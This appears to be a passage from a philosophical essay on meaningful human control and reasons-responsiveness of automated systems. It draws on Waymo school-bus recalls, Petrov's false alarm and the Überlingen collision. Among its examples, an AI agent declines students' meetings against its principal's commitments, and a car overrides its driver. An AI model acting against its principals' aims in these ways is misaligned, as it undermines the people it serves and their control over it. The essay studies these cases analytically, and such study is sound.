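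This suggests testing the forbidden stop by asking whether a different operator would have made it. If the company has encouraged its staff to use their judgement, so that most of them would have used the depot command, the stop is the company's. If no other operator would have dared to, the stop is hers. The permitted stop is clearly the company's, since any operator who had read the notice would have sent the vehicle round.

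Some philosophers reject the common objection that organisations lack free will and act only when people or markets make them. Frank Hindriks argued in 2008 that collective agents can have the freedom that responsibility requires. In 2014 Kendy Hess defended the free will of corporations using ideas from the theory that weak reactivity comes from. She argues that a suitably organised corporation acts from its own reasons-responsive mechanism. If she is right, the company does not lose control of its vehicles merely because operators carry out its decisions, just as a person does not lose control of her arm because nerves move it.

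The group-agent view fits the delivery company better than the delivery service. The company has managers, goals and a policy, while the service is the combination of software, operators and rules that it uses to deliver groceries. If the company is the agent, the service is its mechanism, and what matters is whether the company reacts to reasons through it. The software's place in this view is odd because it has no vote or office in the company, yet on most evenings it determines whether an operator may act at all.

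### People using tools

One can also deny that organisations or systems act. Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything, because an action belongs to whoever forms the intention and moves her body to carry it out, and only individual people do that. On this view, machines are tools. If a gardener sets a timer and the sprinkler comes on at dawn, the gardener has watered the lawn. Similarly, an operator who reroutes a vehicle turns it round using software.

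This tool view works well whenever a person intervenes. The operator performs the permitted stop and the forbidden stop, the officer performs the police block, and in the override the operator sends the vehicle in. But in the original case nobody gives an order, so we would have to say that the managers who deployed the vehicles drove this one into the closed street while they were at dinner. That isn't absurd, since a gardener can water the lawn with a sprinkler that comes on while he is asleep. But whether the managers could have reacted to the closure would still depend on the software, the operators and the thirty-second rule, so the tool view needs the wider mechanism as much as its rivals do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise include the operators in the system whose behaviour has to vary with human reasons.

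A real case of the override shows how little a person may have to do. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the vehicle sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

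The agent gave a wrong answer about a bus but did not steer the vehicle or tell it to go. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice. The software combined the wrong answer with its own instructions and resumed the journey. The agent therefore did not pass the bus in the way a driver does, and probably nobody else at Waymo had that bus in mind. On the effect view, Waymo's system passed a school bus.

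Sven Nyholm, writing in 2018 about self-driving cars and military robots, agrees with the tool view that humans are responsible but gives the machine a larger part. He grants that such machines have a limited kind of agency, because they pursue goals in some domain by representing their surroundings. But they do so under the supervision of people who set their goals and can stop or alter them. He calls this a human-robot collaboration in which the humans are in charge, and he thinks we should look to those humans for responsibility. That is chiefly the driver if the car has one who must keep watch, and otherwise more likely the people at the company who monitor the car's performance and update its software. For the bus in Austin, this moves attention from the agent in Michigan to the engineers and managers who decided what effect one word from an agent could have.

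| View | Permitted stop | Forbidden stop | Police block | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final effect | The service reacts | The service reacts | The service reacts | The service does not react |
| Procedures | The service reacts | Only the operator reacts, unless policy outranks procedure | The officer reacts | The service does not react, if the rules allow the order |
| Group agent | The company reacts | The company reacts only if other operators would have done the same | The officer reacts | The company does not react |
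| Tools | The operator reacts | The operator reacts | The officer reacts | The operator does not react |

For weak reactivity, the best answer combines parts of these views. The change must be in the vehicle's movement, because braking that an operator cancels does not keep the hose clear. The change counts as the service's action if people and software bring it about while doing the work the company gave them. This excludes the officer, and it means the company cannot disown a mistake an operator makes while doing her job. It remains doubtful whether the forbidden stop counts, because the operator's job is to keep vehicles out of trouble but she used means she was not authorized to use.

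### Petrov's report

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He was supposed to pass such a warning up the chain of command as an attack, but he reported a malfunction. He told interviewers years later that he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new satellite system, and that the ground radar showed nothing. The alarm was false, and the satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds. Most of what is publicly known about his orders and reasoning comes from his own recollections.

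On the procedure view, the false-alarm report was Petrov's action, not the warning system's. But the Soviet Union had put an officer between the computers and the high command, even though a direct cable would have been quicker, presumably because it wanted someone to judge what the computers reported. If so, Petrov did what his post was for, though in a way his instructions did not allow. The same argument applies to the operator who makes the forbidden stop, if the company employs people because they notice things that software misses.

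Petrov's decision also resembles the override, since in both cases a human dismissed a machine's warning, whether or not the warning was correct. If his decision was part of how the warning system worked, the operator's order to drive on was part of how the delivery service worked. We can't credit the system for a human override that prevents a war and then blame only the human for one that cuts off a fire hose.

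The warning system might not have reacted without Petrov. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that another officer on that shift would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the system reacted if we hold fixed that Petrov was on duty, but probably would not have reacted if we hold fixed only that some trained officer was. Similarly, the forbidden stop may show a lot about one operator but very little about the delivery service on an ordinary evening.

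### What has to stay the same

Fischer and Ravizza discuss a case in which they think the mechanism changes. Brown is addicted to a drug called Plezu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their suggestion that someone like him might act otherwise only because a strong reason gives him "considerably more energy or focus". They conclude that with the extra energy, he would be acting from a different mechanism. If so, his response to a very strong reason is no evidence about the mechanism from which he actually takes the drug.

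This conclusion protects Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is all of a piece. If Brown had a single mechanism that could react only to strong reasons, one reaction would show only that it could react to strong reasons. McKenna objects that they have no basis for ruling this out. They seem to infer two mechanisms from the fact that Brown reacts to some reasons and not others, but a single mechanism with a limited capacity would explain this just as well. They also applied the idea inconsistently. Two years later, they accepted that the agoraphobic who would run from a fire was responsible for staying at home, although a fire surely gives a person more energy.

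McKenna's objection rules out telling mechanisms apart merely by which reasons they react to, though it doesn't provide another criterion of sameness. Haji avoids this problem because he identifies mechanisms by the agent's values and the motivation behind the desire that led to the action. That motivation, which he calls the motivational base, includes whatever strengthens or weakens the desire. A severe addict's desire for the drug has such a strong base that perhaps only fear of immediate death could overcome it. Haji can therefore allow that the addict's mechanism would react to that fear and still deny that the addict acts freely, because the mechanism would react to so little else.

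Software has no desires, but parts of it play roughly similar roles. The software and the rule book rank some aims above others, such as avoiding obstacles above keeping to the schedule, and this ranking is something like a scheme of values. The considerations for and against driving on during a particular trip are like a motivational base. What the software registers and predicts is closer to belief, which can change while the mechanism stays the same.

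Suppose each delivery vehicle has a smoke detector and an emergency mode in which it abandons the delivery and pulls over. The wind carried the smoke away on the evening of the fire, but if it had blown the other way, the vehicle would have stopped short of the cones. Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of Brown suggests that the emergency mode is a different mechanism, since it gives one reason a force that it lacks in ordinary driving. On Haji's criterion, the reaction counts if smoke always ranks above deliveries, because only the input has changed. It probably does not count if the detector starts a separate program with its own priorities.

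This makes too much depend on how the programmers arranged the code. Two vehicles might behave identically in every circumstance, yet only one would count as weakly reactive. It seems better to include the emergency mode in the mechanism whenever the detector is on, as it was that evening. But then Jerry Garcia, who was also watching and ready to intervene, might seem to be part of the mechanism behind Zappa's playing. The two cases differ in ownership, because the company chose the detector and relies on it, whereas Zappa doesn't know Garcia is there.

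Handing control to a human raises a similar difficulty. In the closed street, the software drove and the operator could only watch. If the mechanism includes only what influenced the vehicle that evening, she is not part of it, and a scenario in which she reroutes the vehicle involves a different mechanism. Her rerouting would then not count as the service's reaction, though it was the only one that seemed to make the service weakly reactive to closures. If the mechanism also includes the standing arrangement for requests, her reaction counts. This wider reading suits a service that relies on operators in situations its software can't handle. It should not extend to everyone who might have helped, such as an engineer whom an operator calls at home, unless such calls are part of how the service normally works.

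In Austin, the agent took part, so the agent belongs to the mechanism on either reading. If the agent had answered "Yes", the vehicle would presumably have waited, and one such possibility is enough for weak reactivity.

Software updates make this a practical problem, and Waymo's trouble with school buses began with one. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo explains that its vehicles had long included features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' actions. As a result, a vehicle waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The remedy, released in November, stopped the software from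 prioritizing moving out of the way over waiting for the bus.

On Haji's criterion, as adapted to software, the August release did not change the mechanism. It changed the predictions, which are like beliefs, and the ranking that caused the trouble was apparently already there. The November release changed the ranking and so created a new mechanism. This is a strange result, because the November release was meant to restore what the vehicles had done before August. Because the August release kept the same mechanism, the fact that the vehicles used to wait for buses counts as evidence about the mechanism that later made them drive past. The faulty vehicles were weakly reactive, since they would have waited if the predictions had been different.

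Other updates are harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that on 18 May 2026 seven of its vehicles had entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones. The remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and changed how the software ranked them against other hazards, which in Haji's analogy are changes to beliefs and values. It also gave people a larger part by enabling more help from remote assistance. Waymo's engineers could reasonably call this an improvement to the same system. Anyone using the improved system's behaviour as evidence about the seven vehicles in May, however, should call it a different mechanism, because the remedy changed the very things that had gone wrong.

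### How late a reaction may come

Suppose an operator gets the delivery vehicle out of the closed street five minutes after it has stopped on the hose. She has responded to the closure, but too late for it to count as staying out. The time limit depends on the purpose of the reason, and the fire brigade closed the street so that water could flow and its crews could move. A vehicle that enters but backs out before it gets in anyone's way has therefore reacted in time, but if it leaves only after the crew has lost water, the service has at best limited the damage.

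The time available also determines who can react. When two aircraft are seconds from colliding, the collision avoidance system may be the only part of the cockpit fast enough to respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report van den Hoven's earlier argument that a pilot should therefore check his working environment beforehand, or have others inspect it for him, to see whether it will let him do what he ought to. If he neglects this and later cannot prevent a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. If he had no fair chance to find the fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers or the inspectors.

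A system can also react to a reason but stop while the reason still applies. On 22 September 2025, in the first event that Waymo later traced to its August release, a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus but went on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The vehicle seemed to react at first, but it had reason to wait until the children were safe. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a related collision in which a vehicle had followed the directions of a police officer directing traffic, but the officer was then temporarily obstructed.

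The company behind a vehicle reacts much more slowly. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October. A company committee decided on 30 October to release a fix ahead of schedule, and the fix reached every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The company reacted too late for any bus that a vehicle had already passed, but it did react for the sake of later ones. French later argued that we expect organisations to change their ways after causing harm they did not intend, and that if they knowingly don't, we may hold them responsible for the earlier harm too.

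Waymo could also have reacted faster by stopping driving near schools. Austin ISD, the city's school district, told the company in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, to keep its vehicles off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it said that the November update had made its vehicles better than human drivers in such situations.

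The company could suspend a service. In April 2026, after vehicles had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place. A committee of the same name had approved the school-bus fix in October. Because concerns about both buses and freeways reached this committee, the freeway decision is fairly good evidence that the company could also have suspended service around schools.

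### A record over time

Nicole Vincent, a philosopher sympathetic to much of Fischer and Ravizza's theory, would judge a mechanism by whether it responds to reasons sufficiently often in the actual world over a span of time, rather than by how it would respond in possible scenarios. Her main complaint is that their version of moderate reasons-responsiveness cannot justify blame or retributive punishment. Fred, the agoraphobic, passes a test that requires only one possible reaction, even though he has a very poor record of leaving home.

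Waymo's school-bus record is unusually public. Cameras on Austin's buses film the vehicles that pass them. A contractor filters the footage before officers decide which cases are violations, the district's police explained in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. After media reports, NHTSA, the federal regulator, opened its investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Later counts and events appear in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

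| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known event that Waymo attributes to the August release | NHTSA |
| 17 October 2025 | Regulator opens an investigation | NHTSA |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo updates all affected vehicles | NHTSA |
| 20 November 2025 | District counts 19 violations since the school year began, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update | Austin ISD |
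| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and attributes 12 citations to the fault | NHTSA |
| 12 January 2026 | Vehicle passes a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer | NTSB |
| Mid-January 2026 | District counts 24 violations | School Transportation News |
| 25 March 2026 | Another vehicle passes a stopped bus in Austin | Talk1370 |
| 9 November 2026 | Regulator announces a review of the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles | The Straits Times |

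The system does well throughout on the test of possible scenarios. Its vehicles could recognise a school bus, and they would have waited if the predictions in the autumn or the answer in January had been different. Its actual record looks worse. In November the district calculated an average of 1.5 violations a week, and there were five more violations by mid-January, over eight weeks that included the winter holidays. When the regulator announced its review a year later, it said that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update.

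The record is still hard to use for Vincent's test because it counts only failures. To know whether the vehicles responded sufficiently often, we would also need to know how many stopped buses they met and waited for. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers is about rates, so 24 violations alone can't confirm or refute it. The company also says that it has had no citations since March 2026, but part of that time was the summer holiday, when few school buses were running. Failures can even stop entirely because the vehicles no longer meet the situations in which they could fail. Rivers reports that Waymo took its vehicles off freeways altogether after eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. The vehicles will therefore stay out of closed freeway lanes without responding to the closures.

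The failures also have different causes. The five violations that followed Waymo's letter may have involved vehicles that were still waiting for the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. The January event involved a human who misread a picture or a situation, and it could have happened with perfect software. The regulator's new review is meant to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Until it is finished, nobody can say how many of them should be attributed to the mechanism that Waymo repaired.

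Vincent has no firm view on how long the span of time should be and mentions a lifetime only as an illustration. This is tolerable for a person, since most people keep roughly the same mechanism for years. For a driverless vehicle, the length of the record depends on which updates create a new mechanism. If the November update created one, that autumn's violations belong to a mechanism that no longer exists, and the new one started with no violations on its record. A company could then avoid a bad record by changing its priorities often enough. If the update did not create a new mechanism, Waymo must answer for the whole record, including a fault that its engineers found and removed.

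Assessing the company separately from its vehicles avoids some of this. Waymo remained the same company through every update, and its committees had to deal with one school-bus report after another. Under Vincent's test, we can ask how often they responded to those reports in time to protect the next child. A response that takes eight weeks doesn't count as a reaction by the vehicle at the bus stop, but it is part of the company's record, as is its refusal to suspend service during school hours.

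## What counts as a sufficient reason

All the verdicts on the delivery service so far depend on the assumption that the fire brigade's closure was a sufficient reason to turn back. The customer waiting for her groceries and the manager who promised them by seven might disagree. Whether the closure was sufficient depends on whose reasons count, whether a reason is a fact or somebody's motive, and how strong a reason must be.

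### Whose reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human ones. A system may sometimes neglect the reasons of its operator or deployer and still be under meaningful human control, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people along the chain, such as designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers. They allow this because they think a person can control a result from far away and long beforehand. A legislator who never sees a driverless car can still have some control over what it does at a red light. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the car to follow the traffic rules but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them, so it should sometimes neglect the reasons of the person nearest to it.

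The delivery service's chain includes its programmers, operators and managers, and the council that made the traffic rules. The fire officer neither designed nor runs the service, but her closure is part of the chain because the law allows her to close streets.

Such an open chain also includes people with bad reasons, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. They imagine a military commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. She uses it in an unlawful attack and gains the military advantage she wanted. They argue that the weapon tracks the relevant reasons. It does not respond to some important moral considerations, but it responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to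 be morally good.

This verdict prevents the commander from pleading that the weapon was out of control. The attack was deliberate, and she is culpable. But the verdict fits badly with the idea of a sufficient reason, because the military advantage explains her attack without justifying it.

Under weak reactivity, we can hold the person who used the weapon responsible without treating her motives as good reasons. The mechanism behind the attack includes her decision to use the weapon. If she would have called off such an attack in some possible scenario, such as one where a school stood next to the target, then the mechanism could react to a sufficient reason, even if the weapon can't tell a school from a barracks. Like Matilda, who kept waltzing, she knew what she ought to do but did something else.

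### Facts and motives

The trouble with the commander comes from an ambiguity in the word "reason", which Veluwenkamp (2022) examines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the one a person acts on. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, while Donald Davidson's influential account treats a motivating reason as a belief paired with a desire. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

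Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons. Theories of reasons-responsiveness are meant to explain, among other things, why people with irresistible addictions are not responsible for taking drugs. Such an addict has a motivating reason to take the drug, since he craves a high and believes that the drug will give him one, and he reliably acts on this reason. If control only required responding to motivating reasons, he would have it. But he cannot act on his normative reasons to stop, such as the better life he would have. Meaningful human control owes part of its plausibility to these theories, so it should require tracking the same kind of reason.

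This matters to engineers because several attempts to turn the tracking condition into design requirements describe reasons as intentions or plans. Suppose an operator confuses the closed street with another one and intends to send a vehicle through it. A vehicle that tracks her intention will drive onto the hose, but one that tracks the normative reason will stay out of the street. Weak reactivity also requires normative reasons, because a mistaken intention like hers does not justify an action.

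If Veluwenkamp is right, it is hard to argue that the commander's weapon tracks the relevant reasons. One could resist this conclusion by adopting reason internalism, the view that people's reasons for action always depend on their motivations. Some internalists would say that the commander has no reason to spare civilians if she cares nothing for them. Many people find this hard to accept, as Veluwenkamp notes, and other internalists avoid it by appealing to the motivations that everyone would have under ideal conditions. But then a system should track those ideal motivations rather than the commander's actual ones.

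### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

If reasons are facts, it may be unclear whose they are. The hose in the road is a reason for the operator to turn the vehicle round, but it is equally a reason for any programmer or passer-by who can do so. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. A reason is agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it. A woman who visits her mother because it is *her* mother has an agent-relative reason. If she goes because the visit will produce happiness, her reason is agent-neutral, and she would have just as strong a reason to visit a stranger if that would produce as much happiness. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

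Veluwenkamp sees a difficulty with using tracking to find out who is responsible. Tracking is supposed to identify the people who control a system as those whose reasons it follows, but if all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator has no reasons that the designer lacks. He thinks the most plausible solution is to use tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons, and to use the tracing condition to determine who is responsible.

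Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that roles tie reasons to particular people. They discuss the head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. As a member of her institution she must keep unpublished work confidential, and as a supervisor she must make time for her students. The duty of confidentiality enters the agent's instructions because of the positions she holds, and in that sense the reason is hers, even if perhaps any rational person has some reason to respect confidentiality. They concede that their reply covers only systems that act for someone with such a role.

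Many people at the delivery service have such roles, and their duties overlap. The operator, the manager who wrote the rules and the engineer who maintains the software all have jobs that give them a reason to keep vehicles out of closed streets. When a vehicle turns back at the cones, its movement alone does not show whose reason it has followed. We can tell from their roles who should have made sure that it could turn back, which is useful after an accident, but this is closer to tracing than to tracking.

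Weak reactivity does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, since it does not matter whose reason the system reacts to. Roles still help identify which reasons a system should be able to react to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a driverless car can be under meaningful human control even if it cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict or the norms for carers and patients. No one's role in the delivery service involves either of these, but anyone who runs vehicles on public streets has to deal with the fire brigade.

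### From the next turn to the law

*Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to steer right is proximal, because it is simple and comes just before the car turns. Her plan to go home is more distal, and her aim of doing well at work, for which she needs an early night, is more distal still. The norms and values of a society, including the laws through which a government expresses its reasons, are the most distal. Only the order of the reasons matters, so the intention of someone on Earth to make a vehicle on Mars avoid a crater is more proximal than the plan for the mission, even though the vehicle may take fourteen minutes to respond.

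Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or software can drive. In 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and its driver died in the crash. The car could track his proximal intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to reach his destination safely, and the car could not reliably respond to this more distal reason. Besides missing the lorry, it could not recognise that he was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he did not react to its warnings. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, provided it makes a car better at responding to their plans.

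An AI agent can fail in the same way without any accident. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the research head's agent declines several meetings over a week, each for a good reason. Most of the people it turns down are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. Together, the refusals conflict with her commitment to her students, even though no single one does.

When reasons conflict, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a system could follow a simple algorithm. It responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and it follows the most proximal of the reasons that remain. In their example, John comes across a car accident on his way home and doesn't feel like stopping. He pushes the accelerator, but his car pulls over, makes an emergency call and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than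 his plan to go home. They do not advocate such cars, and they note that a different algorithm could give more weight to the driver's freedom.

This algorithm would keep the delivery vehicle out of the closed street, because the law on closures is more distal than the delivery schedule. But a more distal reason is not always a stronger one. Suppose an elderly man needs more time to lift his bags out of the vehicle. The operator wants the vehicle to wait another minute, but the company's schedule requires it to leave. No law applies, and the schedule is more distal than her intention, so the algorithm makes the vehicle leave, even though her reason is probably better.

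The scale also does not separate good reasons from mere motives. Veluwenkamp and Baum and colleagues both observe that normative and motivating reasons can each be proximal or distal, as they can in the delivery service:

| | Motivating | Normative |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal | An operator intends to send the vehicle left | A hose lies across the road ahead |
| Distal | The company plans to deliver every order by seven | Fire crews need clear streets to save lives |

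### Three standards of sufficiency

A normative reason can count in favour of turning back without being strong enough to justify it. Whether it is strong enough depends on what we take into account, and there are at least three possible standards:

- By the facts, a reason is sufficient if everything that is true, whether or not anyone knows it, justifies turning back.
- By the available information, it is sufficient if turning back is justified by what people and software in the service knew or could reasonably have found out.
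- By the system's own rules, it is sufficient if those rules require the vehicle to turn back.

These standards often agree, but they conflict when something goes wrong with the announcement of a closure. Suppose that under the company's rules, a street is closed if and only if the company has a fire brigade notice for it.

In one case, the fire brigade closes Mill Street but forgets to send a notice or put out cones. The facts give sufficient reason to stay out, but the company's rules give none. The available information gives sufficient reason if the vehicle's camera shows smoke and fire engines, because the service could have worked out that the street was closed, but not if the fire is in a back courtyard and the crew has only just arrived.

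In another case, the fire is in Mill Lane, but a dispatcher types "Mill Street" in the notice. There is sufficient reason to stay out of Mill Street under the company's rules, but not according to the facts. The operators have no grounds to doubt the notice unless the fire brigade has published a correction they could have read.

| Situation in Mill Street | By the facts | By the available information | By the company's rules |
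|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no notice, nothing to see | Sufficient | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |
| Closed, no notice, smoke and engines on camera | Sufficient | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
| Open, mistaken notice, no correction | Not sufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Open, mistaken notice, published correction | Not sufficient | Not sufficient | Sufficient |

The available information seems the fairest standard for blame, since nobody should have to answer for a closure they couldn't have known about. But it is hard to say what the service could reasonably have found out. The company could check the fire brigade's website every minute or pay someone to stand on each corner. The more we expect it to spend on finding out, the less this standard differs from one based on the facts.

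For weak reactivity, the facts are the better standard for whether a reason is sufficient. One reaction is enough, and it counts only if some part of the system recognises the reason, so the definition of a sufficient reason doesn't also need to include what the service could have known. The facts would be too strict a standard if the service had to react to every closure, including unannounced ones.

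The company can still test its service with a drill. If it sends the operators a fake notice and they keep the vehicles out of an open street, they have not reacted to a reason that is sufficient given the facts. But their response is good evidence of what they would do if the notice were genuine, and that scenario satisfies the condition.

Orders complicate the standard of facts, because giving an order can create a reason. If a police officer directs traffic down the wrong side of a road, a driver has good reason to go that way even if the officer is mistaken, because oncoming drivers are following her directions too. The mistaken notice about Mill Street creates no such reason by itself, since it reports an order that nobody gave.

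### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. A Tupolev was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing with two pilots was carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had a collision-avoidance system, which warns the crew of nearby traffic and, if necessary, instructs them to climb or descend. The final minute appears in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators:

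| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | System warns of traffic | System warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; system instructs them to climb | System instructs crew to descend, and they soon do |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | System instructs crew to descend faster |
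| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | System instructs crew to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Three seconds after the first instruction to climb, a copilot on the Tupolev had pointed out the contradiction, and the pilot in command had replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back on the column, which stopped the descent from getting faster. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the column forward again.

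When the controller first told the Tupolev's crew to descend, they had no other instruction. According to the BFU, he spoke too late to ensure the prescribed distance between the aircraft. But the Boeing was still flying level, so descending would at least have taken the Tupolev out of its path. Given the facts, the instruction was probably a sufficient reason to descend. It stopped being one a few seconds later, when the Boeing began to descend too, although nobody had withdrawn it. Baum and colleagues call practical reasoning defeasible, meaning that a new consideration, here the Boeing's descent, can overturn a conclusion that was justified without it.

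Once the Tupolev's crew received the instruction to climb, they had sufficient reason to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention that collision-avoidance systems on nearby aircraft coordinate with each other. The systems on the Tupolev and the Boeing had given opposite instructions in the same second. The instruction to climb was a good reason largely because the Boeing's crew was following its instruction to descend. If the Boeing's pilots had ignored their system and climbed, the instruction would have been a bad reason for the Tupolev's crew to climb.

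It is harder to judge whether the Tupolev's crew had enough information. The Boeing's crew did not report their descent until thirteen seconds before the collision. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left. But both of the Tupolev's pilots had received training on the collision-avoidance system in late 2000. If they understood how the systems on the two aircraft coordinate, they had enough information to see that they should climb.

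The rules of the time may not determine whether the crew had sufficient reason to climb. The BFU found that the regulations and procedures for collision-avoidance systems were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* traces part of the problem to ambiguous rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which national regulators and manufacturers interpreted differently. The organisation now agrees that pilots should follow the system over the controller, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's training site. The BFU lists the crew's decision to keep descending among the immediate causes, but it investigates accidents to prevent others, not to assign blame. Its finding therefore does not settle whether the crew had sufficient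 reason to climb given the information they had.

The proximity scale does not help here, because climbing and descending were equally proximal and both instructions served the same distal aim of avoiding a collision. Roles don't help either. The copilot who pointed out the instruction to climb had no official function on that flight, but this did not weaken the reason to climb.

The Tupolev's crew and the controller nevertheless formed a weakly reactive system. If the controller had given the same instruction a minute earlier, the crew would presumably have descended and the aircraft would very probably have missed each other. That scenario is close to what happened, but a far stranger one would also satisfy weak reactivity.

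### Strange reasons and easy rules

A millionaire promises to pay for a children's hospital if a certain delivery vehicle turns round at four minutes past seven. The company's directors learn of the promise and tell an operator, who has a stop button, to turn the vehicle round. The hospital is a sufficient reason to do so, the directors recognise it, and the vehicle turns round because of it, so the system of people and vehicle is weakly reactive. But by the same reasoning, almost any machine that a person can switch off would be part of a weakly reactive system, even a driverless bulldozer that cannot detect people.

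Strange reasons are a problem in the delivery service because its ability to react to one reason doesn't mean it can react to others. Waller's distinction between weakly and strongly sufficient reasons might exclude the hospital because it is much weightier than an ordinary closure, but it would not exclude a small reason that is just as strange, such as a director's bet for charity.

It seems better to count only reasons that are likely to arise in the system's work, or that people must heed because of their roles in running or regulating it. For the delivery service, these include closures, burst water pipes and police officers directing traffic, but not the whims of millionaires. The limit should not be too narrow, though. If the only reason that counts is the closure of this street, on this evening, with the cones exactly this far apart, the only case left to consider is the actual one,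 in which the vehicle drove in. The service, like Matilda, would then fail the condition simply because it had failed once.

The opposite danger arises if the company decides for itself what counts as sufficient. Suppose its rules count a closure as a sufficient reason to turn back only if the software finds no gap. There was a gap in the cones, so by this standard the vehicle had no sufficient reason to stay out of the closed street. If the vehicle always turns back when there is no gap, the service even meets the strong standard for closures. The commander could defend her weapon in the same way. If only her own aims can provide a sufficient reason, the weapon cannot fail as long as it does what she wants.

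The standard must therefore come at least partly from outside the system. Regular receptivity already depends on an outsider's judgement, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look to public traffic rules for the standard in automated driving. Baum and colleagues want other reasonable people to be able to challenge the values and limits that a person sets for an AI agent. In the delivery service, the fire brigade could then object to the company's definition of a closure. Outside rules can also be wrong or contradictory, as they were in 2002, so they cannot replace the facts.

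A company can still legitimately reduce the number of reasons its vehicles need to respond to by changing where they drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane. If the delivery service operated only on a private estate where all vehicles stopped whenever the fire alarm rang, its vehicles might not need to recognise closed streets. But if the company removes closures from its rules and keeps driving through the city, its vehicles will still encounter closed streets.

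## From a recognised reason to a changed action

The fire brigade's closure can keep a delivery vehicle out of the street only if it somehow affects the steering. On the way from the notice to the wheels, it has to get through five steps:

1. A component of the system, human or machine, registers the reason.
2. The component represents it as bearing on the action, so that the closure counts against entering this street and isn't just a fact about the city.
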